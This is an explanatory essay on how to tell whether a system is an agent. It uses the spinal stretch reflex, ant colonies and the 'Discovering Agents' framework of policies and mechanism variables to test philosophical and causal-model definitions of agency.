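# Is a spinal reflex a policy? How to decide which systems are agents

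## What the question asks

In philosophy, biology and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts for goals of its own. Researchers mostly agree that a person choosing where to live is an agent and a rock rolling down a hill is not. They disagree about many cases in between, including insects, simple machines and parts of animals such as the spinal cord. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) call determining whether a system has agency "notoriously difficult".

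*Discovering Agents* (2022), a paper by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, proposes a way of settling such cases. It treats agents as systems that would change their policy, roughly their rule of behaviour, if their actions affected the world differently. Zachary Kenton, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, summarised the paper on 18 August 2022 in a post of the same title on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. DeepMind's announcement of the same day, *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), described the method as "a precise experimental process" that can help to assess whether a system contains an agent.

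Ryan Carey, who also works on causal models of AI systems and their incentives, doubted that the process was complete. He commented under zac_kenton's post that the definition works well on a diagram whose variables somebody has already sorted into those that record what happens on one occasion, such as which way a mouse turns, and those that record the rule behind it, such as how likely the mouse is to turn left. A living animal's variables don't come sorted, so anyone applying the definition to an animal must know what counts as a policy and whether any of the causes of that policy count as representations of how the system's actions influence the world.

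This second demand arises because an action comes before its result. Suppose a fencer parries because parrying keeps the blade away. The result of this parry cannot have produced the rule that led to it, so something already present must stand in for the result, perhaps an expectation or a memory of earlier bouts. Carey's point was that in a physical system only such stand-ins can shape the policy, and somebody has to say which of them qualify. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which bases its definition on that of Kenton and colleagues, turns this point into a condition by requiring that an agent be able to represent how actions relate to outcomes.

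Carey then asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy. He also asked whether an ant that decides to fight does so because something inside it represents a wish to keep its queen safe. If so, how accurate would the ant's belief about the coming battle have to be to count as a representation? He was not sure that the paper answers such questions formally, or that anyone could. "These questions don't seem to have objectively right or wrong answers", he wrote. He granted that the definition brings some conceptual clarity, but he thought it mainly shows how hard agents are to identify.

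Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the formalism relies on the sorting of variables, and pointed to an appendix that derives the sorting from a game played many times. He said that people would have different spinal reflexes if humans had evolved under other conditions. He therefore saw the reflex as "an agentic decision by evolution", much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He gave the same answer for the ant's decision to fight. He thought the ant probably falls a little short of being a "proper agent", his term for a system that is agentic in itself, but he described his thoughts as half-developed.

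Everitt's appendix partly meets the demand about policies. His remarks on the two cases help less, because they answer a different question. When Carey asked whether the reflex is a policy, Everitt told him where the reflex came from. He again replied about ancestry when Carey asked what inside the ant produces the decision to fight. Ancestry may matter a great deal, but getting from ancestry to an answer about the ant itself takes an argument. Everitt also left the doubt about objective answers unresolved.

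### Five terms

A policy is a rule that gives an output, or a probability for each output, for every input the system can receive. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, calls this an "agent function" and gives the example of a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The vacuum cleaner sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. This rule covers every situation the machine can meet, and a table of inputs and outputs would express it equally well. The word "policy" doesn't imply that the system deliberates.

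An agent is a system that acts for goals of its own. Kenton and colleagues take the central feature of agents to be that they are moved by reasons. They give the example of a firm that sets its price to maximise profit, which chooses the price because of the effects it expects the price to have. The dispute is over what more a system needs in order to have "goals of its own".

A reflex is a fast, stereotyped response to a stimulus, and a spinal reflex is one whose circuit runs through the spinal cord without needing the brain. Someone who treads on a drawing pin lifts the foot by a spinal reflex. Medical definitions often add conditions. Ooi, Leong and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Tendon Reflex*, define a reflex as involuntary, repeatable and unlearned. When the question is agency, it is better to leave out "unlearned", because experiments, rather than a definition, have to settle whether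 a spinal circuit can change with experience.

A representation is an internal state that stands for some condition, guides behaviour on that basis, and can be wrong. One example is a commuter's belief that the last train leaves at midnight. The belief stands for a fact about the timetable, and she arrives at the platform at ten to twelve because of it. If the timetable has changed, the belief is wrong and she is stranded.

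The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires. As Dennett (1981) explains in *True Believers*, one assumes that the system is rational, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. In his example, a woman answers the telephone, learns that the caller will be home within the hour with the boss for dinner, and asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle of wine in it, without knowing the physics involved. Kenton and colleagues offer their definition as an alternative to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it, depending on how one reads Dennett.

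### The knee jerk, step by step

The stretch reflex is the simplest spinal reflex and the one that physiologists have studied most. The knee jerk is its familiar form. Singh (2025), in *Spinal Reflexes*, a chapter of a university textbook, traces the circuit from the tap of the doctor's hammer to the kick:

1. The sensor. The hammer strikes the tendon at the knee and so stretches the quadriceps, the large muscle at the front of the thigh. Small sensors inside the muscle, the muscle spindles, stretch with it, and their nerve fibres begin to fire faster.
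2. The spinal connection. These fibres enter the back of the spinal cord and connect directly to motor neurons, the nerve cells that drive the quadriceps. They also excite intermediate cells, which quieten the motor neurons of the hamstring, the opposing muscle.
3. The muscle. The quadriceps contracts while the hamstring relaxes, and the lower leg kicks.

The stretch reflex depends on the spinal cord, though physiologists once thought it was a property of muscle alone. According to Principles of Neural Science's *Sensory-Motor Integration in the Spinal Cord*, Liddell and Sherrington showed this early in the twentieth century by cutting nerve roots at the cord. Cutting either the incoming or the outgoing root abolished the reflex, so the signal has to travel into the cord and back out. Later measurements showed that it passes through only one junction between nerve cells there. The signal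 crosses the cord in less than a millisecond, and a single junction takes 0.5 to 0.9 milliseconds, which leaves no time for a second. Most of the reflex's delay is travel time. Ooi and colleagues give 25 to 45 milliseconds from the stimulus to the start of the muscle's response, depending partly on how far the muscle lies from the cord.

The stretch reflex doesn't need the brain, but the brain influences it. A separate set of nerve cells, the gamma motor neurons, adjusts how sensitive the spindles are to stretch, and Ooi and colleagues list the cortex, the cerebellum and the brainstem among the centres that act on those cells. Principles of Neural Science reports that stretch reflexes are weaker and much more variable in intact animals than in animals whose higher brain centres have been disconnected from the spinal cord. Anyone deciding whether the reflex is a policy therefore has to say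 whether the reflex includes these controls.

The contraction also tends to undo the stretch that triggered it. This effect is regular and looks useful to the body, so it is tempting to call it the arc's goal. That makes Carey's example harder to classify than a rock.

### People, rocks and the cases between

Kenton and colleagues begin with clear cases. Humans are their prototype of an agent, because a person who is told that an action now has different consequences will usually act differently. Their example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. It reduces the flow as well as a purpose-built plug would, but it would not change its size if the pipe were wider.

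If a definition counts a person as an agent and a rock as a non-agent, that is only weak evidence for it, because rival definitions do the same. A person has many features associated with agency, including settled ways of acting, the ability to revise them, expectations about results and preferences among those results. A rock has none of them. A definition that requires only one of these features therefore classifies people and rocks the same way as one that requires them all. The two definitions disagree only about systems that have some of the features but lack others, or that only arguably have them. The knee-jerk reflex responds to stretch very regularly, and one can describe it fully without mentioning expectations. An ant that joins a fight may protect its queen whether or not anything inside it represents her safety.

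Published definitions differ over such systems. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, counts anything that acts in an environment as an agent, and its examples include a worm, the wind, gravity and a lamp. Its narrower category of "purposive" agents, which have preferences and act on them, is closer to the sense used here. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) has a much stricter definition, and even a thermostat fails to meet its minimum. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) treats borderline cases as a reason to study the interactions within a whole system rather than the properties of an isolated "agent". That may be good advice for some kinds of engineering, but it does not help someone who needs to know whether a particular system would change its behavior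 if the effects of its actions changed. Kenton and colleagues want to know this because a system that competently pursues a goal can be dangerous in conditions its designers did not foresee.

### Policy, agency and mind

People who argue about reflexes and ants often confuse three questions: whether the system has a policy, whether it is an agent, and whether it has a mind.

Having a policy is not the same as being an agent. A pocket calculator, for example, has a complete rule from key presses to displays. *Intelligent Agents* grants that one could view the calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" on receiving "2 + 2 =", but remarks that this would hardly help anyone understand it. Similarly, a program that has learned by trial and error and then stopped learning keeps its policy, but in general it is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. So showing that the knee jerk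 is a policy would not settle whether it is an agent.

Agency and mind also need separate treatment. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), by the philosopher Stephen Stich, quotes an early passage in which Dennett holds that some computers "undeniably" are intentional systems, whether or not any computer can be conscious or have thoughts. An intentional system is one that the intentional stance predicts efficiently. In *True Believers*, Dennett makes the bolder claim that any system the stance predicts reliably and in abundance is a believer in the fullest sense. That claim doesn't by itself establish that such a system is conscious.

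We can decide whether a spinal reflex is a policy without a theory of feeling. Sherrington studied reflexes in cats after cutting through the brainstem, which blocks sensations of pain. Principles of Neural Science reports that the cats' stretch reflexes survived and usually grew stronger. Carey's two demands likewise concern policies and agency rather than feeling. A state can stand for a condition, guide behaviour and be wrong without anyone first showing that the system is conscious, even though his word "representation" may suggest conscious thought. We can therefore apply his demands to an ant while leaving open whether it has a mind.

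### The order of the decisions

Someone judging the reflex or the ant has six things to decide, and the order matters. A test of whether a policy adapts means little until one has specified the policy and the system it belongs to.

1. The system: the arc in the spinal cord or the whole animal, and with ants perhaps the colony.
2. Its policy: which inputs and outputs the rule connects, and what separates the rule from a single response.
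3. What its behaviour shows: how far an observer can get by watching the system and predicting it from the intentional stance.
4. Whether it adapts: whether the policy changes when the system's outputs come to have different effects.
5. Whose adaptation counts: only the system's own, or also that of the evolution, design or training that produced it.
6. What it represents: whether anything inside the system stands for the outcome of its behaviour, and could be wrong about it.

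## Choosing the system: a reflex arc, an animal or a colony

When someone treads on a drawing pin and the foot jerks up, the thing that reacted could be the reflex arc, the spinal cord or the person. Abel and colleagues put this choice of boundary first among the commitments that a judgement of agency needs. They borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person wielding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may belong with the person or with the surroundings. (They also hold that every such boundary is an arbitrary choice, which is a further claim.)

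Withdrawing a foot takes a slightly more complicated reflex than the knee jerk. Sensors in the skin of the sole respond to damage, and their fibres run to the spinal cord. Intermediate cells there excite the motor neurons of the muscles that bend the leg and quieten those of the muscles that straighten it. Other connections cross the cord and stiffen the opposite leg, which has to take the body's weight. The three boundaries divide these events up differently:

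| System | Inputs | Outputs | Left outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arc, from the skin sensors to the muscles of one leg | Damage to the sole; signals from the brain and from other parts of the cord | The foot lifts | The other leg, the brain, and whatever the person does next |
| The spinal cord | Nerve signals from skin, muscles and joints; commands from the brain | Nerve signals to the muscles of both legs and much of the rest of the body | The brain, the skin sensors and the muscles themselves |
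| The person | Light, sound and touch, including a shout of "mind the pin" | Everything she does, from lifting the foot to putting on shoes | The pin, the floor and other people |

The reflex arc and the spinal cord overlap, but neither contains the other. The arc includes skin and muscle outside the cord, and the cord includes connections to the other leg that are not part of the arc.

The choice of boundary affects what an observation means. Suppose a doctor warns a patient before pricking her foot, and the foot moves less than it did without the warning. We can say that the patient changed her response, or that her reflex arc gave a different output because it received a different input from outside the arc. Both descriptions fit the same recording from the leg muscles, so a report that "the reflex adapted" is incomplete unless it names the system.

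### Movement that the whole creature guides

Philosophers have often held that only the whole animal acts. Desmond and Huneman describe a similar approach in recent biology, which holds that we can understand an organism's behaviour only by reference to the goals of the whole organism, rather than those of a collection of parts. If this is right, a reflex arc is not an agent, but we still have to distinguish what an animal does from what merely happens inside it.

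Harry Frankfurt's "The Problem of Action" (1978) is a classic attempt to explain the contrast between what an agent does and what merely happens to him. Many philosophers held that a movement is an action if a suitable mental state, such as an intention, caused it. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* presents Frankfurt's concept of guidance as an alternative to these causal theories. In a summary of the paper, Carter stresses that a movement's earlier causes do not matter on this view, as long as the person guides the movement as it happens.

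Frankfurt calls a movement purposive when its course adjusts to compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with it. Pupils dilating as the light fades meet this definition, but a mechanism inside the person dilates them, not the person herself. An action requires the person's own guidance, though she need not intervene all the time. Frankfurt's example is a driver who coasts downhill and never adjusts anything because he is satisfied with the car's speed and direction. He still guides the car, because he is ready to correct it.

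Frankfurt thought that the same contrast exists in much simpler creatures. When a spider walks, it moves its legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the legs move but the spider isn't walking. Frankfurt concluded that nobody can explain the contrast with faculties or concepts that don't apply to spiders. His argument assumes that spiders lack the mental states that causal theories require, but *Mind and Reality*, a lecture course, asks whether we can be sure that they have no intentions. If they do have intentions, the argument loses much of its force against causal theories, though walking would still differ from having one's legs pulled.

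Foot withdrawal looks like the pupil case. The foot starts to rise before the person can decide anything, so unlike the coasting driver, who could have braked, she cannot yet intervene. A moment later she can, by holding the foot up, hopping, or putting it down away from the pin. On Frankfurt's account, a single continuous movement can therefore begin as something that happens to her and end as something she does. An ant walking towards an intruder resembles the unstrung spider, but if its opponent starts dragging it along by one leg, it resembles the spider on strings.

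Frankfurt's contrast doesn't include a way to tell who or what is guiding a movement. Involvement of the brain can't be the criterion, because the circuits that control the pupils run through the brain, yet people don't guide their own pupils. With people, we rely on a fairly firm sense of what we ourselves do, but we need another criterion for a spinal cord or an insect.

### Burge and the single-celled swimmer

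Tyler Burge, a philosopher of mind and perception, proposed an account of agency in "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms" (2009), and repeated much of it word for word in his book *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He meant it to cover even single-celled organisms without crediting them with beliefs or intentions. He started from examples such as eating, swimming and navigating, which he thought we rightly regard as active whether a human or a paramecium does them. He suggested that they are all "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism", which comes from the individual's central capacities and not purely from its subsystems.

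Burge applied this to a feeding paramecium. The animal rotates so that the opening of its gullet faces the food, and he attributed that rotation to the whole animal. He attributed the widening of the gullet to a subsystem. Proteins also pass through the animal's membranes, but he didn't count this as engaging the whole animal's behaviour.

Burge distinguished three grades of bodily event. The highest is action, such as eating or swimming. Shivering, coughing and sneezing are behaviour of the whole organism, and useful to it, but they are usually passive. Muscle spasms, rapid eye movements and the classical reflex arc are not behaviour, because we attribute them to parts of the organism. On this scheme, the arc that lifts the foot is two grades below action. An ant acts when it turns towards an intruder, closes in and grips it, because it coordinates its senses, legs and jaws to do so.

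These verdicts are plausible, but Burge's reason for his verdict on the reflex is faulty. He wrote that in larger animals, a process is central rather than peripheral roughly when the central nervous system controls it. He added that in relatively complex animals the classical reflex arc "does not even go through the central nervous system". But anatomists count the spinal cord as part of the central nervous system, and even the knee jerk reflex passes through it. Taken literally, Burge's guideline counts spinal reflexes as central, as it does swimming.

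Replacing "central nervous system" with "brain" creates other problems. The hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, starts and stops shivering, and circuits in the brainstem produce coughs. Shivering and coughing would then count as actions, but Burge says that normally they are not. Single cells are also a problem because they have no nervous system. The nucleus can't take its place, since it helps to regulate nearly everything a cell does, including digestion. It also has little direct part in some of Burge's central examples. When a swimming alga turns towards light, sensors and ion channels in its membrane do most of the steering.

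Burge did not offer his description as a definition, and he expected examples to explain much of what he meant. Examples are adequate for swimming and eating, where people agree about them, but they help less with disputed cases. The spinal cord coordinates two legs when it lifts one foot and braces the other, so in a sense it coordinates subsystems. Burge would reply that the coordination has to come from the individual's central capacities, but to apply that criterion we would already need to know whether the individual is the cord or the person.

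### A boundary that the system draws for itself

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde tried to avoid this dependence on an observer who already knows what the individual is. They started from a description they hoped nobody would dispute: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment. They drew three conditions from this description.

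**Individuality** requires the system to mark itself off from its surroundings. An observer can treat a desk, a lamp and a pen as one "workplace", but nothing holds them together as a unit. A living cell, by contrast, keeps rebuilding the membrane that separates it from everything else. One argument for this requirement is that if agents needed an observer to draw their boundaries, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end.

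**Interactional asymmetry.** The system must be the active source of its dealings with the environment. Barandiaran and colleagues considered defining this by where the energy comes from, and rejected the idea because a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence have a similar problem. For most of the way down, a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it are physically very much alike. The authors settled on modulation, meaning that the system changes the conditions under which it and the environment affect each other. They write this as:

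- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
- Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

Here S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they interact. The equations for S and E have the same form, so they treat the system and the environment alike. The equation for p breaks this symmetry, because over some period T the system's own state alters some of the conditions in Q. The diver's muscles take her from standing on solid ground to falling freely, after which gravity moves her.

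**Normativity.** The modulation must be subject to a norm that the system itself generates, so that the system can succeed or fail by its own standard. A bacterium meets this condition because it can fail to find food and die as a result, but a planet does not, because it cannot fail to follow the law of gravity.

The paper applies these conditions to several cases. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual, and the warmth serves the kitten's needs, but the mother is the source of the interaction. A person with a Parkinsonian tremor is an individual and the source of the movement, but the tremor serves no norm. Of these cases, only a bacterium swimming towards its food meets all three conditions.

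For individuality, their full definition requires a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would tend to run down if it were cut off. The system must also modulate its interaction with the environment in a way that helps maintain some of those processes. The definition applies to a system "for a particular coupling", so a system may be an agent in one of its interactions with the environment and not in another.

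By this standard the arc is not an individual, because it doesn't rebuild its own cells. The rest of the body feeds and repairs them, and would go on living if this one arc failed. The arc does form a loop of sorts, since its cells pass signals to one another and lifting the foot ends the damage that started the signal.

The person is harder to judge. She is an individual, and withdrawing the foot protects her body, so whether she counts as an agent depends on whether she is the source of the movement. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent is not driven to act by "internal, sub-systemic modules", which seems to rule reflexes out. Yet they accept the person with the tremor as the source of her movements, although a tremor also comes from a part of the nervous system that she does not control. If the tremor meets the asymmetry condition, foot withdrawal should meet it too. Foot withdrawal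 then meets all three conditions, and the person counts as an agent when she withdraws her foot, which Frankfurt and Burge would deny.

The paper's treatment of the bacterium suggests an answer. A bacterium also steers with a specialised subsystem, but its metabolism modulates that subsystem. So perhaps a local mechanism contributes to an action when the condition of the whole organism regulates that mechanism. In an intact person, the brain adjusts the strength of spinal reflexes, but it can't do so after an injury has cut it off from the spinal cord. The same reflex arc might therefore contribute to an action in the intact person but not in the injured one, which makes this answer more precise than excluding all reflexes.

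A single ant easily meets the individuality condition, and when it forages for its own food it meets the other two as well. But an ant that joins a battle may well die in it, so fighting does little to maintain the processes that make up the ant. It helps to maintain the colony instead. If the norm has to come from the system that is acting, this suggests that the system may not be the ant.

### The colony as a candidate

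An ant colony comes close to meeting the definition. The queen lays eggs that become workers, and the workers feed the queen and the brood. Each process supports others and would eventually stop without them. Colonies also regulate their interactions with the environment, as when foragers shift their routes to follow food that has moved. Barandiaran and colleagues leave room for such cases, since they list social processes among the possible scales of autonomy and allow autonomous systems to share some of the same material. In a later restatement, *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy.

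If a colony chose just as a typical ant does, there would be little reason to treat it as a further system. Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt tested whether colonies choose differently from their workers, using *Temnothorax*, a genus of small ants that nest in ready-made cavities such as hollow acorns and cracks in rock. When their nest is damaged, scouts inspect new sites and recruit nestmates, and they recruit sooner to a better site. Once enough ants have gathered at one site, the scouts start carrying the rest of the colony there. An isolated ant will also choose a site, so experimenters can give the same choice to one ant and to a whole colony.

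In "Emergence of Group Rationality from Irrational Individuals" (2011), Sasaki and Pratt gave isolated ants and whole colonies a choice between two nests. One was darker and the other had a smaller entrance, and these ants like both features. They then added a decoy, a nest clearly inferior to one of the two but not to the other. Since the decoy was never the best option, it should not have affected the preference between the original two. It changed the preferences of isolated ants but not those of colonies.

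Sasaki and Pratt's "Groups Have a Larger Cognitive Capacity than Individuals" (2012) tested isolated ants and whole colonies with a choice of either two nests or eight, half of them good and half poor. Isolated ants chose worse when there were eight, but colonies coped much better. Sasaki and Pratt attributed the difference to how many nests each ant had to assess. Each scout in a colony visited only a few, while the colony as a whole covered them all. An ant on her own had to visit many more, which seems to have overloaded her.

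Sasaki, Pratt and three colleagues reported in 2013 that ant colonies chose better than isolated ants when two nests differed only slightly in quality, but worse when the difference was large. They explained both results with a model of recruitment, in which each recruited ant can recruit others. This feedback amplifies small differences in quality, but it can also commit a colony to the worse nest before enough ants have found the better one.

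These results are good evidence that the colony's rule for choosing nests differs from the isolated worker's, since a colony is more consistent than its members in some conditions and makes mistakes of its own in others. The results are weaker evidence that the colony is an agent. Sasaki and Pratt explain the colony's behavior by the workers' behavior, and a collective rule might come from many simple interactions without the colony having any goal of its own. The comparison also uses isolated ants, which may not behave as they would in their colony.

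### Whole or part?

If we count the colony as an agent, a worker ant that rushes at an intruder looks rather like the reflex arc that lifts the foot, since each is a local mechanism that protects something larger. Someone who holds that actions belong to the whole animal must then say whether the whole is the ant or the colony. Answering "the ant, because the ant is the agent" assumes what the criterion was meant to establish. Frankfurt's and Burge's accounts both have this problem, because Frankfurt's criterion refers to guidance by the agent and Burge's refers to the central capacities of the individual.

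The best reply is that a system can be part of something larger and still be an agent. The reflex arc fails because it doesn't maintain itself or do anything to secure its own maintenance. A worker ant repairs its own body, navigates, and can switch from seeking food to fleeing when conditions change. We can check this without first deciding whether the colony is an agent, and it would still be true if the colony were one. Since Barandiaran and colleagues judge agency for one coupling at a time, they can also allow that the worker is an agent when it forages for itself and the colony is an agent when it moves to a new nest, without having to choose between them.

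The reply is limited because workers depend heavily on their colonies and most do not reproduce, so their independence is a matter of degree. It also relies on self-maintenance as the mark of an individual, which not everyone will accept. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that people usually call a robot an agent because its parts hold together and it does something its designer finds useful, but neither fact gives the robot norms of its own in their sense. Kenton and colleagues would ask instead whether the robot would act differently if its actions had different effects, and a machine that never repairs itself could pass that test.

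Someone judging whether a fighting ant is an agent therefore has two candidate systems, the ant and its colony, and evidence about one may not apply to the other. A colony could send out more fighters as the threat to its nest grew, even if every ant followed a fixed rule.

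## Deciding what counts as a policy

The most permissive answer to Carey's question about the reflex comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error. In their standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe a policy roughly as a mapping from the situations a learner perceives to the actions it takes in them, and compare it to what psychologists call stimulus–response rules. On this reading, a system can have a policy even if it never learned it and can't follow any other.

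The stretch reflex fits easily. If the system is the arc, the input is the stretch of the muscle and the output is the muscle's electrical activity, then to a first approximation:

muscle activity = gain × stretch

The gain is the strength of the reflex. If the gain were 5 units per millimetre, a stretch of 2 millimetres would produce 10 units of activity and a stretch of 4 millimetres would produce 20. Real reflexes have a threshold and a ceiling, and they vary from one tap to the next. A more accurate rule would therefore give a probability for each level of activity, and it would also be a policy.

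A doorbell has a policy too. It rings while someone presses the button and otherwise stays silent, which covers every input it can receive.

In the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig call a system that works like this a "simple reflex agent". It selects its action from what it perceives now and ignores everything it perceived earlier, as their two-square vacuum cleaner does. They call anything an agent if it perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, and a doorbell arguably does both. Their label therefore doesn't settle the matter in favour of reflexes or imply that the system has goals of its own.

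### Turner's case for the neutral word

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that people should call a trained neural network a policy rather than an agent. Reinforcement learning researchers had been calling their programs agents since at least 1995, long before today's large networks existed, so the habit is not evidence about how those networks work. Turner compared the habit to a detective calling one of the suspects the criminal. He accepted that a network might plan towards a goal it represents internally, and was willing to call that kind of computation agentic once somebody had found it.

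Some commenters objected to changing an established term. One pointed out that several agents can share a single policy, so swapping one word for the other would make some technical work unintelligible. Another worried that calling the whole input–output rule of AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, a policy could confuse people. AlphaZero searches through possible moves before choosing one, and one of its components is already called the "policy network". A third commenter replied that a policy is any way of acting that depends on the situation, however much searching goes into it.

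A further comment made Turner's point stricter. A policy is a function, which does nothing by itself, so only a physical system that carries it out could be an agent. Carey's question therefore needs a small correction, because the arc has a policy rather than is one. The arc, the spinal cord or the person might be an agent. The objection about shared policies supports the same distinction, since two agents that share a policy can't both be identical to it.

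### A rule that could have been different

Kenton and colleagues use "policy" more strictly. They define a decision rule as a function that maps the information available at a decision, and a source of randomness, to an outcome. A policy is the set of such rules for all of one agent's decisions. These definitions are close to the thin reading, but Kenton and colleagues also treat the rule as a variable in its own right.

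"Discovering Agents" models a system with two kinds of variables. Object-level variables take a value on one occasion, and each has exactly one mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on the other object-level variables. In the paper's example, a mouse on an icy floor turns left or right in search of cheese. The turn is an object-level variable, and its mechanism is the mouse's decision rule. The mouse's final position is another object-level variable, and its mechanism is the chance of slipping. A policy is thus the mechanism behind the system's own output. It stays fixed during one run but may differ between runs, and it can have causes, which the paper's algorithms try to find.

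The strict reading requires more of the investigator than of the system. Kenton and colleagues advise that it should be fully clear how to measure and intervene on each variable, and on each mechanism too. An investigator can learn a doorbell's rule by pressing the button repeatedly, and change the rule by rewiring the bell. An investigator can also measure the gain of a stretch reflex by stretching the muscle repeatedly, and lower the gain with a drug such as baclofen, which doctors prescribe for spasticity. Both systems therefore have policies even on the strict reading, once somebody has specified what counts as one occasion and which inputs belong to it.

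Those specifications are easy to get wrong. Kenton and colleagues mention that an earlier paper, co-written by Everitt, caused some confusion by drawing a policy as though it were an object-level variable. A commenter on zac_kenton's post objected that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it and the only evidence for it is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. This objection doesn't apply to reflex gain, which experimenters can alter, but it may apply to a rule inferred only from watching an ant.

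### Finding the policy in a repeated game

The appendix that Everitt recommended to Carey, Appendix B, derives the sorting of variables from a bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines. In each round, a player chooses a machine, *X*, and receives a reward, *U*. The appendix proceeds in four steps:

1. Write out two rounds. The object-level variables are the first choice and reward, *X*₁ and *U*₁, and the second, *X*₂ and *U*₂.
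2. Add the mechanisms. Each choice has a policy behind it, and each reward has payout odds. The policy in round two depends on what the player chose in round one and what she won, so arrows run to it from *X*₁ and *U*₁.
3. Marginalise the events of round one. This means removing *X*₁ and *U*₁ from the model by averaging over the values they could have taken. The odds in round one used to influence the later policy through *U*₁, and they now have a direct arrow to it.
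4. Merge the rounds. The two policies become one variable, and so do the two sets of odds. To observe the merged policy is to observe the policy in round two, but to intervene on it is to set the policy in both rounds.

The resulting model has one choice, one reward, one policy and one set of odds, with an arrow from the odds to the policy.

An example with invented numbers shows where that arrow comes from. Suppose the left machine pays out 80% of the time and the right one 20%. The player chooses at random in round one, and in round two she stays if she won and switches if she lost. She will play left in round two if she tried left and won (0.5 × 0.8) or tried right and lost (0.5 × 0.8), so the probability that she plays left is 0.8. If someone swaps the odds in both rounds, that probability falls to 0.2. The model no longer includes the events of round one, but the odds still determine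 how likely she is to arrive at the rule "play left".

The construction also explains how consequences can shape a policy even though an action comes before its result. The reward in round two arrives too late to affect the choice in that round, so the player responds to round one instead. The merged model treats the odds in the two rounds as the same. That is reasonable if the odds are stable, or if an experimenter changes them in both rounds, but misleading if they change only after the first round.

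Knowing "just" the object-level variables of a repeated game, as Everitt put it, includes knowing where each round ends. For a slot machine this is obvious. Kenton and colleagues make it equally clear for the mouse, by supposing that an experimenter repeatedly puts it back on the ice and that it can adapt only on the basis of earlier runs. The experimenter then reads its rule from a large number of runs after its learning has settled. (For complete precision, they note, the number would have to be infinite.)

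Behaviour outside the laboratory rarely comes in such units. For a leg, a round could be one stretch of a muscle, one stride or a week of practice. The commenter who worried about imaginary mechanisms also objected that people can switch policy after a single event, so assuming that policies stay fixed within an interaction is dangerous. A poker player who catches her opponent bluffing may play the rest of the hand differently. The construction doesn't allow this change if a round is a whole hand, but it does if a round is a single bet, because the change then falls between rounds.

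### One leg, two gains

Reflexes in the human calf illustrate this difficulty. Experimenters often study them with the H-reflex, an electrically triggered version of the stretch reflex. They stimulate the sensory fibres in a nerve behind the knee, which bypasses the muscle spindles, and record the response of the soleus, a calf muscle that helps keep a standing person upright. In *Amplitude modulation of the soleus H-reflex in the human during walking*, Capaday and Stein (1986) measured the H-reflex at different points of the step. In everyone they tested, its size varied strongly over the step and was greatest while the foot was on the ground.

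The reflex was also much larger when people stood still than when they walked, by a factor of up to 3.5. Capaday and Stein compared the two at the same strength of stimulus and the same level of muscle activity. A more active muscle tends to give a bigger reflex because its motor neurons are already closer to firing, but matching the activity ruled this out as the explanation. They pointed out that strong reflexes help a standing person hold a position but would resist the bending of the ankle in a swinging leg.

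Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the gain is 5 when someone stands and 2 when she walks:

| Posture | Stretch | Muscle activity |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 2 mm | 10 units |
| Standing | 4 mm | 20 units |
| Walking | 2 mm | 4 units |
| Walking | 4 mm | 8 units |

We can describe the arc as having two policies, "multiply by 5" and "multiply by 2", and switching from one to the other when the person sets off. We can also describe it as having a single, unchanging policy with two inputs, posture and stretch. Both descriptions produce every row of the table, so no further measurement of the same kind could favour either.

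Whether the reflex follows a different rule in walking than in standing depends partly on which input one chooses. In *Soleus stretch reflex modulation during gait in humans*, Sinkjær, Andersen and Larsen used a motor to rotate the ankles of people walking on a treadmill, which stretched the muscle itself. While the foot was on the ground, the reflex was as large as in standing. This method keeps the muscle spindles in the circuit, and changes in their sensitivity may make up for a weaker response in the spinal cord. An investigator who takes the nerve signal as the input may therefore find that walking changes the rule, while one who takes the muscle's stretch may find no change while the foot is on the ground. The stretch reflex did vary over the step as a whole, so choosing stretch as the input doesn't remove the problem.

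### Every changing policy can become a fixed one

The trick of turning posture into an input works in general. Let π*ₜ* be a system's policy on occasion *t*, *oₜ* its input (including any reward from the previous occasion) and *aₜ* its output. Suppose that experience changes the policy according to some learning rule *L*:

π*ₜ*₊₁ = *L*(π*ₜ*, *oₜ*, *aₜ*)

Write *hₜ* for the record of all inputs and outputs before occasion *t*. Anyone who knows the first policy, the learning rule and this record can work out the current policy by applying *L* once for each past occasion. So there is a single function Π that takes the record as an extra input and always gives the same output as the changing policy:

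Π(*hₜ*, *oₜ*) = π*ₜ*(*oₜ*)

Π never changes. If the learning is partly random, Π gives probabilities instead of definite outputs. If something outside the record, such as a drug, alters the system, one can add it to the inputs.

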